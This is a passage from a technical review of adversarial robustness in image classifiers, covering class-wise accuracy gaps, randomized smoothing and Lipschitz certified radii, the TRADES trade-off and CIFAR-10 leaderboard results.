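| Zhao and colleagues | Adversarial training | 84.0% | 46.4% | 16.8% | 49.7% |
| Zhao and colleagues | TRADES | 81.5% | 48.2% | 25.9% | 50.6% |
| Zhao and colleagues | FRL | 82.3% | 46.5% | 28.1% | 48.6% |
| Zhao and colleagues | CFA | 78.6% | 50.4% | 26.7% | 53.0% |
| Zhao and colleagues | WAT | 81.1% | 46.0% | 29.5% | 47.8% |
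| Zhao and colleagues | DAFA | 82.1% | 48.1% | 29.0% | 50.2% |
| Zhao and colleagues | RSLAD | 82.9% | 51.3% | 25.5% | 54.1% |
| Zhao and colleagues | ABSLD | 83.0% | 50.3% | 31.0% | 52.4% |
| Zhi and colleagues | Adversarial training | 83.8% | 47.0% | 18.8% | 50.1% |
| Zhi and colleagues | TRADES | 82.4% | 49.5% | 24.5% | 52.3% |
| Zhi and colleagues | FRL | 83.5% | 46.1% | 26.4% | 48.3% |
| Zhi and colleagues | WAT | 80.1% | 46.8% | 30.9% | 48.6% |
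| Zhi and colleagues | CODAT | 80.6% | 46.6% | 32.3% | 48.2% |

Most of the remedies raise robust accuracy on the worst class but lower it on the others. Compared with TRADES, CODAT raises the worst class by 7.8 points and lowers the others by an average of 4.1. Compared with RSLAD, ABSLD raises the worst class by 5.5 points and lowers the others by an average of 1.7. DAFA has the smallest loss, about 0.4 points, for a gain of 3.1. CFA slightly improves both the worst class and the others but lowers clean accuracy by 2.8 points.

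Some of the loss under standard adversarial training is avoidable. DAFA does better than standard adversarial training on both the worst class and the other nine, but lowers clean accuracy by 1.9 points. TRADES achieves much of this improvement while treating all classes the same.

The small differences mean little because each CIFAR-10 class has only 1,000 test images, so a worst-class accuracy near 30% has a standard error of about 1.4 points. The ranking of the methods can also change with the data and the network. On CIFAR-100 with a smaller network, Zhao and colleagues found that DAFA did worse than TRADES both on average and on the weakest tenth of the classes.

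Zhi and colleagues summarize this trade-off in a "fairness elasticity coefficient", which compares the percentage gain of the worst class with the percentage loss of the average. The coefficient makes methods look better than they are when the worst class starts near zero. CODAT scores 2.81 on CIFAR-100, higher than its 2.03 on CIFAR-10, because accuracy on the worst class doubled from 1% to 2%, which is one more correctly classified image out of the 100 test images in that class.

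### Class gaps in published models

*GF-Score* (Shah, Visavadiya and Padala, 2026) examined 17 CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, which date from about 2019 to 2021. Cats were the weakest class in 13 of the models and dogs in the other four. Automobiles were the strongest in ten.

The score for each class is the correct class's average lead over the next most likely class in the network's confidence, multiplied by $\sqrt{\pi/2}$, with wrong answers counted as zero. The scores are better read as a measure of confidence. Shah and colleagues describe them as certified ℓ2 radii, which is doubtful because confidence depends on a scaling factor, the temperature, that doesn't affect the network's answers or its robust radii. With the softmax function they use for ImageNet, lowering the temperature far enough brings the score of every correctly classified image close to 1.25, however near the decision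 boundary the image lies.

Shah and colleagues conclude that more robust models tend to treat classes less equally, because the gap between the best and worst class grows with the overall score. But the worst class usually improves too. Between a 2019 model and the model with the highest robust accuracy, the overall score rose from 0.126 to 0.465, the gap from 0.234 to 0.333, and the worst-class score from 0.024 to 0.283. Relative to the overall score, the gap was much smaller in the more robust model.

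More data may help the weak classes without lowering the scores of the strong ones. The list includes three pairs of large networks, both from the same research group, where one was trained with extra images. In every pair, that network had a higher worst-class score, and across the three pairs 29 of the 30 class scores were higher. The gap between the best and worst class shrank in two pairs. In the third it grew from 0.121 to 0.348, but the overall score rose by a larger factor, from 0.111 to 0.480.

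## Certified radii under randomized smoothing and Lipschitz networks

The robust accuracies for cats and automobiles were measured by attacking adversarially trained networks. Certified radii are instead proven lower bounds on robustness. A certified radius may be small because another class is close, because the proof is loose, or because the network lost robustness when it was restricted to a form that a proof can handle.

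### A majority vote over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing turns any base classifier into a new one that comes with a certificate:

1. Make many copies of the input and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value.
2. Classify each copy and answer with the class that gets the most votes.
3. Use the vote count to calculate $p$, a lower bound on the winning class's true probability that holds with high confidence, usually 99.9%.
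4. If $p$ is above 1/2, certify an ℓ2 radius of $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$.

The formula comes from the case where the base classifier's boundary is flat. If that boundary lies at a distance $r$ from the input, a noisy copy stays on the correct side with probability $\Phi(r/\sigma)$, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable. Solving $p=\Phi(r/\sigma)$ for $r$ gives the certified radius. Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019 that, for a given $p$, no other shape of boundary lets an attacker change the majority answer with a smaller step.

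| Noise level | Radius for $p=0.6$ | Radius for $p=0.99$ |
|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.58 |
| σ = 1 | 0.25 | 2.33 |

For the same $p$, four times the noise gives four times the radius. At σ = 1, a vote with $p=0.72$ certifies about the same radius as one with $p=0.99$ at σ = 0.25. But more noise usually makes the noisy copies harder to classify, which lowers $p$.

The number of copies also limits the radius. With the usual 100,000 copies, even a unanimous vote proves only that $p$ is at least 0.99993. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) points out that this limits the radius to about 3.8σ, or 0.95 at σ = 0.25. Larger radii therefore need more noise.

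Cohen and colleagues trained their base classifier on noisy images. The table gives this method's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, as Sun and colleagues report it.

| Noise level | Radius 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.25 | 81.3% | 66.7% | 50.0% | 32.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| σ = 0.5 | 68.7% | 57.6% | 45.7% | 34.0% | 23.7% | 9.4% | 0% |
| σ = 1 | 51.5% | 44.1% | 36.5% | 29.4% | 23.8% | 13.1% | 6.0% |

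Raising σ from 0.25 to 1 lowers accuracy at radius 0 by almost 30 points, and only 6% of the images gain a certified radius of 2.0. These figures are now mainly of historical interest, but later methods show the same pattern.

### How noise erases a small region

Suppose the minus class fills a disc of radius 1 in a plane and the plus class fills everything outside it. A base classifier that labels every point correctly has a robust radius of 1 at the centre of the disc. The smoothed classifier labels the centre minus only if more than half of the centre's noisy copies land inside the disc. The share that lands inside is $1-e^{-1/(2\sigma^2)}$.

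| Noise level | Copies of the centre inside the disc | Robust radius of the centre after smoothing | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.25 | 99.97% | 0.97 | 0.85 |
| σ = 0.5 | 86.5% | 0.86 | 0.55 |
| σ = 0.75 | 58.9% | 0.54 | 0.17 |
| σ = 1 | 39.3% | 0 (wrong label) | 0 |

The smoothed minus region is also a disc, and it shrinks as σ grows because a point near its edge has more plus than minus around it. At about σ = 0.85 the disc disappears, and the smoothed classifier predicts "plus" everywhere.

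Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*, prove that this happens to every bounded region if the noise is large enough. If a class's region fits inside a ball of radius $R$ in $d$ dimensions, no point in it gets a certificate once

$$\sigma>R\sqrt{\frac{2}{d}}.$$

Smoothing does not eliminate a region that extends to infinity inside a cone, but it moves the region's tip inward by a distance proportional to the noise level σ. With two classes, this happens to every cone narrower than a half-space.

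The bound becomes very restrictive in high dimensions. For CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions and σ = 0.25, it rules out certificates in any region that fits inside a ball of radius 9.8. The noise added to an image has a typical length of about 14, while half the smallest ℓ2 distance between training images of different classes is 1.375. An isolated ball of radius 1.375 around an image has almost no effect on the smoothed prediction, because almost none of the noisy copies land in it. A smoothed classifier can succeed only if its base classifier's regions extend much further in most directions.

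Mohapatra and colleagues also note that all images with pixel values between 0 and 1 fit inside a ball of radius $\sqrt d/2$. If a class region is confined to that ball, no input can be certified for that class at σ = 0.708 or above, whatever the dimension. A network can avoid this limit by extending the region to inputs with pixel values below 0 or above 1. Many of the noisy copies already have such values.

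### Which classes lose as the noise grows

Mohapatra and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with noise and smoothed them at the same noise level. The table's average over all images counts each misclassified image as having a radius of zero.

| Noise level | Accuracy, weakest class | Accuracy, strongest class | Average radius, all images | Average radius, correct images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.12 | 67.8% | 93.4% | 0.28 | 0.34 |
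| σ = 0.25 | 55.4% | 89.2% | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| σ = 0.5 | 42.4% | 81.9% | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| σ = 1 | 20.8% | 72.8% | 0.50 | 1.07 |
| σ = 2 | 5.4% | 53.2% | 0.38 | 1.40 |
| σ = 3 | 1.2% | 41.0% | 0.32 | 1.80 |

The accuracy gap between the weakest and strongest classes doubled from 26 points at σ = 0.12 to 52 at σ = 1. In the paper's examples, accuracy on cats fell from 67% to 22%, while accuracy was 92% on automobiles at the lower noise level and 68% on ships at the higher one. The average radius of correctly classified images rises with σ, partly because the harder images drop out of the average. The average over all images peaks at about σ = 0.5 and then falls.

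These results fit the theory, but they don't prove that the cat region shrank as the disc does, because nobody knows the cat region's shape. Cats are also the weakest class in many networks without smoothing.

Training on noisy images makes a large difference. When Mohapatra and colleagues smoothed networks trained without noise, at least three quarters of the classes had 0% accuracy at σ = 0.25. Part of this loss must come from the lack of noise in training. Training on noisy copies also spreads each class out, which counteracts some of the shrinkage, especially for compact classes.

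But it doesn't cancel the shrinkage exactly. At σ = 1, training on 10 noisy copies of each image instead of one raised the accuracy of the weakest class from 22% to 28%, while 50 copies lowered it to 3%. Mohapatra and colleagues conclude that researchers should avoid very large noise levels and adapt the noise in training to the geometry of the data.

Adapting the noise in the vote itself is more difficult, because the certificate assumes that every input within the radius gets the same noise level. Suppose a system uses σ = 0.25 for inputs within 0.3 of the disc's centre and σ = 1 for all others. The formula still gives the centre a certified radius of 0.85. But an input 0.4 from the centre gets the larger noise and is classified as "plus", so the certificate is false.

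One remedy is to cap the certified radius at the distance where the noise level changes, here 0.3. This keeps the proof valid, but each region of constant noise must then be at least as wide as the radii it is meant to certify.

### What the average certified radius rewards

Many papers on smoothing compare methods by this average over all images, called the average certified radius. Sun and colleagues show that a classifier that ignores its input can do surprisingly well on this measure. If it always answers "cat", every vote is unanimous, and the tenth of CIFAR-10's test images that show cats get a radius of 3.8σ. At σ = 1, the classifier's average certified radius is 0.38, compared with 0.534 for Cohen and colleagues' training method.

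Sun and colleagues prove that this average can grow without limit as the number of noisy copies increases. The growth is extremely slow, because doubling the radius of a unanimous vote from 3.8σ to 7.6σ would take more than 400 trillion copies. The measure's preference for easy images is more important in practice. A small increase in $p$ changes the radius at the rate

$$\frac{dR}{dp}=\frac{\sigma}{\varphi(\Phi^{-1}(p))},$$

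where φ is the standard normal density. With σ = 1, this rate is about 2.6 at $p=0.6$, 38 at $p=0.99$ and 297 at $p=0.999$. Below $p=0.5$ the radius is zero, so an improvement from 0.3 to 0.49 counts for nothing.

For example, suppose two images have $p=0.99$ and $p=0.51$ at σ = 1. Their radii are 2.33 and 0.03, and the average is 1.18. If training changes the probabilities to 0.999 and 0.49, the second image loses its certificate, but the average rises to 1.55. The lost certificate lowers the average by less than 0.02, while the first image's radius grows to 3.09.

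To test whether neglecting hard images would improve the score, Sun and colleagues trained on noisy CIFAR-10 images for 60 or 70 of 150 passes through the data. Then they discarded every training image whose estimated probability of a correct answer was below 0.5 (at σ = 0.25) or 0.4 (at the higher noise levels). They continued training on the remaining images with the same number of steps as before. Each cell shows the result without and with discarding.

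| Noise level | Images kept | Average radius | Certified accuracy at 0 | At 0.25 | At 0.5 | At 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.25 | 91% | 0.486 → 0.515 | 81.3% → 81.2% | 66.7% → 69.3% | 50.0% → 53.7% | 0% → 0% |
| σ = 0.5 | 80% | 0.525 → 0.627 | 65.7% → 68.4% | 54.9% → 59.4% | 42.8% → 49.5% | 22.0% → 29.0% |
| σ = 1 | 58% | 0.534 → 0.665 | 51.5% → 46.8% | 44.1% → 42.1% | 36.5% → 37.6% | 23.8% → 28.7% |

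Discarding raised the average radius at every noise level, but it clearly lowered accuracy at small radii only at σ = 1. At σ = 0.25, the network lost 0.1 points of accuracy at radius 0 and gained several points at larger radii. At σ = 0.5, the apparent gain at radius 0 may not be real, because the baseline accuracy is below the 68.7% that the same paper reports elsewhere for this method.

The trade-off is clearer when Sun and colleagues also sample easy images more often and search for noise that makes them harder to classify. At σ = 0.5, this raised the average radius to 0.760, the highest in their comparison, but lowered accuracy at radius 0 to 59.3%. The best earlier method, CAT-RS, averaged 0.757 with 62.3% accuracy. Easy images also influenced its training updates much more than hard ones did, while the reverse was true of ordinary training with noise.

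The average certified radius equals the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius, so gains at large radii can hide losses at small ones. Sun and colleagues recommend reporting certified accuracy at several radii instead. They also accept that the field has progressed, since newer methods certify many more images at large radii.

### Dividing the lead by the steepest possible slope

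A Lipschitz network needs no noise. If a change of size δ in the input can move the network's list of class scores by at most $L\delta$, the certified ℓ2 radius is

$$\frac{\text{highest score}-\text{second-highest score}}{\sqrt2\,L}.$$

The factor √2 covers the worst case, in which the attacker lowers the highest score and raises the second-highest by the same amount. With scores of 2.1 for "cat", 1.9 for "dog" and 0.8 for "horse", and $L=1$, the radius is 0.2/√2, or about 0.14.

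A large lead of the top class score over the runner-up doesn't guarantee robustness without a bound on how fast that lead can shrink as the input changes. Brau and colleagues show that an ordinary network's lead of 10.2 on a CIFAR-10 image disappears within a distance of about 0.07. On the same image, a Lipschitz network has a certified radius of about 0.24.

The simplest way to get $L$ is to multiply the bounds of the individual layers, but the product can be far too large. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has a bound of 2, so the product is 4. Together the two layers leave every input unchanged, so the true value is 1, and the certified radius is a quarter as large as it could be.

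Most Lipschitz networks avoid this by building their layers from matrices that never increase lengths. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) uses orthogonal matrices, which preserve lengths exactly, and mixes information between neighbouring pixels by shifting parts of its internal representation of the image. Its optimizer keeps the matrices orthogonal during training, apart from small numerical errors that it corrects after each pass through the data. This made it practical to train networks with one or two billion parameters.

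The table compares certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 at ℓ2 radii of about 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42. AOL, SLL and BRONet are earlier Lipschitz designs.

| Network | Parameters | Clean accuracy | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 136 million | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| SLL | 236 million | 73.3% | 64.8% | 55.7% | 47.1% |
| BRONet | 68 million | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
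| LipNeXt | 64 million | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| LipNeXt, with generated images | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

Among networks trained without generated images, AOL has the highest certified accuracy at the largest radius, 3.1 points above the smaller LipNeXt network, but its clean accuracy is 9.9 points lower. The training loss may be part of the reason. Brau and colleagues explain that AOL's loss includes a temperature setting, and that raising it improves certified accuracy at large radii but lowers clean accuracy.

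LipNeXt shows a similar trade-off. Of the two networks trained without generated images, the larger had 3.5 points more clean accuracy but 2.6 points less certified accuracy at radius 108/255. Hu and colleagues attribute such losses to overfitting on a small training set. With generated images, the largest LipNeXt network beat AOL in clean accuracy and in certified accuracy at every radius compared. Since more data and a larger network improved both, the classes themselves cannot have forced AOL's loss of clean accuracy.

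The choice of loss also affects which images get large radii. Brau and colleagues describe these losses as ways to divide a limited margin among the images. BRONet's loss gives less weight to images that already have more than the required margin, which leaves more of the network's capacity for the others. LipNeXt's loss, EMMA, adjusts the required margin for each competing class, so that the margin is large mainly for the class that is close.

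On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues trained separate networks for two radii. Their two-billion-parameter network for a radius of 36/255 had a clean accuracy of 57.0% and a certified accuracy of 41.2%. The network for a radius of 1 had 41.0% and 22.4%, so training for the larger radius lowered clean accuracy by 16 points. The best earlier Lipschitz network in their comparison had a certified accuracy of 14.2% at a radius of 1. The improvement at 36/255 was small, since BRONet had already reached 40.7% with the help of generated images.

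Smoothing certifies more CIFAR-10 images at comparable radii when neither method has extra data. With σ = 0.25, CAT-RS certifies 58.8% of the images at a radius of 0.5, while the smaller LipNeXt network certifies 45.9% at 0.42. However, CAT-RS has lower clean accuracy, at 76.3% against 81.5%. Smoothing also needs 100,000 evaluations per image, and its guarantee has a small chance of being wrong because it relies on sampling. A Lipschitz network needs one evaluation, and its guarantee involves no sampling.

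### More data and the remaining limits

Brau and colleagues cite work on CIFAR-10 in which each doubling of the training set added about 5% to certified accuracy. Generated images have added as much as 8% in some experiments, but Brau and colleagues doubt that such gains can continue indefinitely.

Lipschitz methods also don't yet cover the most successful modern designs. Standard attention layers, the central component of transformers, have no finite Lipschitz bound. Researchers have built modified versions with finite bounds, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates comparable to those of convolutional networks.

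Programming errors can also invalidate the certificate. A common way to estimate a layer's bound approaches the true value from below, so stopping early gives an $L$ that is too small and a radius that is too large. Brau and colleagues describe a demonstration in which a flawed certifier reported that a network was robust on 98.42% of MNIST's test images at a radius of 1.58, although attacks found many adversarial examples within that distance.

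### Three causes of a small certificate

For the disc at σ = 0.5, the surrounding class limits the centre's robust radius to 1 for any classifier. Smoothing reduces it to 0.86 because the majority vote can't reproduce the original disc, and the proof certifies only 0.55. A better proof could recover the 0.31 difference, but recovering the other 0.14 would require a different model.

**A nearby class** limits the radius for any model or proof, because the radii of two points in different classes cannot add up to more than the distance between them. For CIFAR-10's training images, this still allows an ℓ2 radius of 1.375, more than three times the largest radius in the LipNeXt comparison. Test images could lie closer to another class than the training images do, and overlap between the classes could impose a separate limit.

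The smoothing formula uses only $p$ and assumes the worst possible boundary, which is flat. *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (2022) shows that the certified radius can therefore be much too small where the boundary is strongly curved, especially in high dimensions. The paper also gives a test for this, using noise spread evenly over a ball. If the certified radius at an image is as large as possible, the probability of the correct answer must fall when the ball grows slightly. That probability rose for about 41% of the correctly classified CIFAR-10 images, so their certified radii were smaller than they could have been.

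This test shows how often the proof underestimates the robust radius, but not by how much. The paper proposes measuring the base classifier's answers under several kinds of noise while leaving the vote unchanged. The extra measurements rule out some of the worst-case boundaries, so the certificate can grow without loss of accuracy. In general, the number of measurements needed for a nearly perfect certificate grows exponentially with the dimension, but two measurements are enough if the boundary is known to be a cone with its tip in a known place.

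A network may also be less robust because its training favoured networks that are easy to certify. *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations* (De Bartolomeis, Clarysse and colleagues, 2023) studied a third kind of certification, which replaces the set of possible outputs of each hidden unit with a larger, simpler set. Training then minimizes the worst error these sets allow.

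De Bartolomeis and colleagues compared certified methods with adversarial training, using AutoAttack to measure robustness. On CIFAR-10, with budgets of 2/255 in ℓ∞ and 36/255 in ℓ2, even the best certified method had up to 25 percentage points more clean error and up to 15 points more error under attack than adversarial training. A loose proof at test time can't explain this gap, because AutoAttack doesn't use the proof. But on MNIST with an ℓ∞ budget, the best certified method was more robust than adversarial training.

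De Bartolomeis and colleagues found the same problem on two concentric spheres in ten dimensions. The spheres were 20 apart and the attacker's budget was 5, so a boundary halfway between them would have been twice the budget away from every point. Certified training still had up to 25 percentage points more clean error than adversarial training and up to 45 percentage points more error under attack. The gap widened as the budget grew or the spheres moved closer together. They suggest that the cause is hidden units that can switch on or off within the budget, because the simplified sets are least accurate for those units.

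The causes can therefore interact. When classes are close, the approximations in a proof matter more, and training that relies on the proof can produce a worse network.

### Allowing confusion between similar classes

A certified radius can also be larger if the guarantee is weaker. Leino and Fredrikson proposed relaxed certificates that allow confusion between similar classes. In the earlier example with scores of 2.1 for "cat", 1.9 for "dog" and 0.8 for "horse", the ordinary radius is only 0.14 because the top two scores differ by just 0.2. If the guarantee is only that the answer will remain "cat" or "dog", the radius depends instead on the gap of 1.3 between "cat" and "horse", and it grows to 1.3/√2, or 0.92.

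The same idea works for smoothing if the classifier first adds up the votes within each group of classes. Suppose σ = 0.5 and the lower bounds are 0.55 for "cat" alone and 0.95 for "cat" and "dog" together. The certified radius is 0.06 for the single class and 0.82 for the group. The group's radius guarantees only that the group keeps a majority of the votes, so the single class with the most votes could still be outside the group.

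With such a guarantee, a cat and a dog no longer conflict, however close they are, because the same answer is acceptable for both. Conflicts with other classes remain. The weaker guarantee is enough for a system that only has to tell animals from vehicles, but it doesn't help one that has to tell cats from dogs.

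## Clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Brau and colleagues point out that adversarial training gives no guarantee of robustness, so researchers can only measure the robustness of adversarially trained networks with known attacks. They have used the same perturbation limits for years, so results from different years can be compared. At a limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by about ten points in 2019. Some later networks lose only one or two points, but the best ones still misclassify a quarter of the test images under attack.

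### How TRADES trades one accuracy for the other

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, introduced TRADES by splitting the error under attack into two parts:

$$\text{robust error}=\text{clean error}+\text{boundary error}.$$

In the five-point example at ε = 0.5, the clean error is 20%, because E has the wrong label. The boundary error is 40%, because C and D are correct but lie within ε of the decision boundary. The robust error is therefore 60%.

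A count of errors usually stays the same when the weights change slightly, so gradient-based training can't reduce it directly. TRADES uses smooth losses instead:

$$\min_f\ \mathbb{E}\Bigl[L(f(x),y)+\beta\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}L(f(x),f(x'))\Bigr].$$

The first loss compares the network's output on the clean image with the correct label. The second compares its output on the clean image with its output on the worst perturbed copy. The weight on the second loss is β, which the paper writes as 1/λ. Standard adversarial training has only one loss, which compares the output on a perturbed copy with the label.

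Zhang and colleagues give an example in which inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the class changes every ε, so every input is within ε of the other class. The Bayes classifier has a clean error of 0% and a robust error of 100%, while a constant classifier has 50% for both. A very small β leads to the Bayes classifier and a very large β leads to the constant classifier.

The change is more gradual on photographs. The table gives their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255), under a 20-step PGD attack. The boundary error is the clean accuracy minus the robust accuracy.

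| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Boundary error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% | 64.8% |
| 0.4 | 87.9% | 41.5% | 46.4% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% | 42.3% |
| 2 | 85.2% | 48.2% | 37.0% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% | 31.1% |

As β grows, each added point of robust accuracy comes with a larger loss of clean accuracy. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.4 adds 15 points of robust accuracy and lowers clean accuracy by 3.4 points. Raising it from 2 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by about the same amount but adds only 2.4 points of robust accuracy. On MNIST, at a budget of 0.1, raising β from 0.1 to 5 adds 4.6 points of robust accuracy and lowers clean accuracy by only 0.25 points.

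With a larger network and β = 6, TRADES reached 84.9% clean accuracy and 56.6% robust accuracy under the same attack. Its robust accuracy later fell to 53.1% under AutoAttack, according to RobustBench. The same leaderboard lists Mądry and colleagues' network at 87.1% clean accuracy and 44.0% robust accuracy, so TRADES was about nine points higher in robust accuracy and two points lower in clean accuracy.

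### The leading models

The table below lists leading CIFAR-10 results, most of them from RobustBench as of 2 April 2026. The two ViT-L/2 results come from *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025), whose model was not on the leaderboard at that date. WRN stands for WideResNet, a common type of convolutional network, and the numbers after it give the network's depth and width. ViT stands for vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and uses attention to relate them. "Best known" is the lowest robust accuracy from any listed evaluation.

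| Model | Year | Norm and budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack | Robust accuracy, best known | Extra images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-70-16 | 2023 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 93.3% | 70.7% | 70.7% | 50 million generated |
| WRN-94-16 | 2024 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 93.7% | 73.7% | 73.7% | 300 million generated |
| WRN-94-16 with MeanSparse | 2024 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 73.1% | as above |
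| ViT-L/2 | 2025 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 95.8% | 75.0% | 75.0% | generated |
| ViT-L/2 | 2025 | ℓ2, 0.5 | 97.0% | 86.1% | 86.1% | generated |

MeanSparse adds an operation to a trained network that removes small variations in its internal features. It seemed to raise the robust accuracy of WRN-94-16 by 1.6 points, but an attack adapted to this operation reduced the accuracy to 73.1%, slightly below the original network's score. The robust accuracy of another entry, a network built around a differential equation, fell from 71.3% to 64.2% when the evaluators reused adversarial examples made for a related model. Croce and colleagues invite such adaptive attacks because new defences could otherwise be fitted to AutoAttack. For most ordinary adversarially trained networks on the list, the two columns differ by at most a few hundredths of a point.

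### The cost compared with an ordinary network

High clean accuracy doesn't show that a network became robust without losing much accuracy, because a larger network might have done even better without adversarial training. The fairest comparison is with a network of the same design trained without adversarial training. Two are available for CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues trained a WRN-34-10 with 95.3% clean accuracy, and RobustBench lists a WRN-28-10 with 94.8%. The robust accuracies are again for perturbations of 8/255 or very close to it.

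| Network and method | Year | Extra images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-10, adversarial training | 2018 | none | 87.1% | 44.0% | 8.2 |
| WRN-34-10, TRADES | 2019 | none | 84.9% | 53.1% | 10.4 |
| WRN-34-10, better data augmentation | 2022 | none | 88.7% | 57.8% | 6.6 |
| WRN-28-10, unlabelled data | 2019 | real images | 89.7% | 59.5% | 5.1 |
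| WRN-28-10, better image generator | 2023 | 20 million generated | 92.4% | 67.3% | 2.3 |
| WRN-28-10, DyART | 2023 | 10 million generated | 93.7% | 63.9% | 1.1 |

Between 2019 and 2022, the WRN-34-10 gained almost four points of clean accuracy and almost five of robust accuracy without any extra images. Part of the early cost therefore came from the training method. (Data augmentation means training on altered copies of the images, for example crops and reflections.)

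The last column probably understates how much clean accuracy is lost to robustness in networks trained with extra images. The ordinary networks did not have those images, and might also have scored higher with them. ViT-L/2's clean accuracy of 95.8% is above that of the ordinary WRN-34-10, but ViT-L/2 has a different design and was trained on far more images, so the comparison doesn't show whether robustness lowered its accuracy.

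The two networks from 2023 also show that the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy remains. DyART's clean accuracy is 1.3 points higher than the other network's and its robust accuracy is 3.4 points lower, though it was also trained on half as many generated images.

Extra data can make a method look better than it is. GAIRAT, which gives more weight to images near the decision boundary, has a robust accuracy of 59.6% on the leaderboard but 38.2% in Xu and colleagues' tests. The leaderboard version is a WRN-28-10 trained with extra data. The 2019 WRN-28-10 that used unlabelled data scored 59.5% without GAIRAT's weighting.

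### How a shortage of data creates a trade-off

Raghunathan and co-authors showed in 2020 that limited data can by itself create a trade-off between accuracy and robustness, and that unlabelled data can reduce this trade-off.

Suppose each input has three features and its correct value is the first feature. A linear model must learn this from one example, (1, 1, 0), whose value is 1. Many sets of weights fit this example. Gradient descent starting from zero finds the smallest, which is (1/2, 1/2, 0).

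To make the model robust, we add a perturbed copy of the example, (1, 2, 1). The correct value is still 1, but the first model predicts 1.5. The smallest weights that fit both examples are (2/3, 1/3, −1/3). They correct this prediction, but the model now mistakenly uses the third feature. If the features vary independently around zero with variances of 1, 1 and 10, the average squared error on new clean inputs rises from 0.5 to 1.33.

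A classifier with the correct weights, (1, 0, 0), makes no errors on clean or perturbed inputs, so the distribution doesn't make this loss unavoidable. The loss occurs because the two examples don't contain enough information to find those weights.

Unlabelled inputs supply some of the missing information. They show that the third feature varies a lot, so a wrong weight on it causes large errors. Suppose we still require the model to fit both examples, but choose the weights whose predictions on the unlabelled inputs stay closest to the first model's. This gives (11/12, 1/12, −1/12). The clean error falls to 0.08, below the original 0.5, and the perturbation no longer changes the prediction.

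Image classifiers can use unlabelled data in a similar way. The second loss in TRADES compares two outputs of the network and needs no label, so Zhang and colleagues suggest estimating it from additional unlabelled images. The 2019 network with unlabelled data was 4.8 points more accurate than TRADES on clean images and 6.5 points more accurate under attack, even though it was slightly smaller.

The effect is clearest in a test by Wu and colleagues, who changed only the mixture of images used to train one vision transformer. They used PGD with 40 steps, a weaker attack than AutoAttack.

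| Share of generated images in training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.2% | 56.9% |
| 20% | 91.3% | 66.7% |
| 50% | 93.3% | 71.3% |
| 90% | 94.4% | 73.8% |
| 100% | 94.4% | 73.6% |

Generated images raised both clean and robust accuracy by about 17 points. Vision transformers overfit small data sets easily, so other designs may gain less. In the TRADES table, by contrast, every gain in robust accuracy came with a loss of clean accuracy.

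When Wu and colleagues raised β from 2 to 6 with this much data, clean accuracy fell from 95.2% to 93.1% and robust accuracy fell from 71.2% to 70.7%. In Zhang and colleagues' smaller network, trained on CIFAR-10 alone, a higher β had improved robustness somewhat. The two experiments differ in network, data and attack, so it's unclear which of these caused the different results.

### Robust Alignment

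Better training methods can also raise both accuracies without extra images, but recent gains are small. Robust Alignment, the April 2026 work by Wang, Ye and colleagues, starts from their finding that perturbing the images closest to the boundary less strongly hardly affects robustness. Their method, RAAT, therefore uses weaker perturbations for these images. It also adds a second loss:

1. Make two altered copies of an image, for example by cropping it differently, and attack each copy.
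2. Blend the two attacked copies into a single image.
3. Train the network so that its output on the blend matches the same blend of its outputs on the two copies before the attack.

If the network gives "cat" a probability of 80% on one copy and 60% on the other, its target for an equal blend of the two is 70%. This is meant to make the network's internal features change gradually with the input, as long as the final label stays the same.

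The table compares RAAT with standard adversarial training and Cons-AT, an earlier method that compares attacked copies of the same image. Each figure is an average of three runs, and the attack is AutoAttack at 8/255.

| Data set and network | Adversarial training: clean / robust | Cons-AT: clean / robust | RAAT: clean / robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 82.9% / 46.7% | 83.4% / 47.7% | 83.7% / 47.9% |
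| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | 87.5% / 51.0% | 86.9% / 50.8% | 87.5% / 51.8% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 56.6% / 25.0% | 58.5% / 25.4% | 58.5% / 25.7% |

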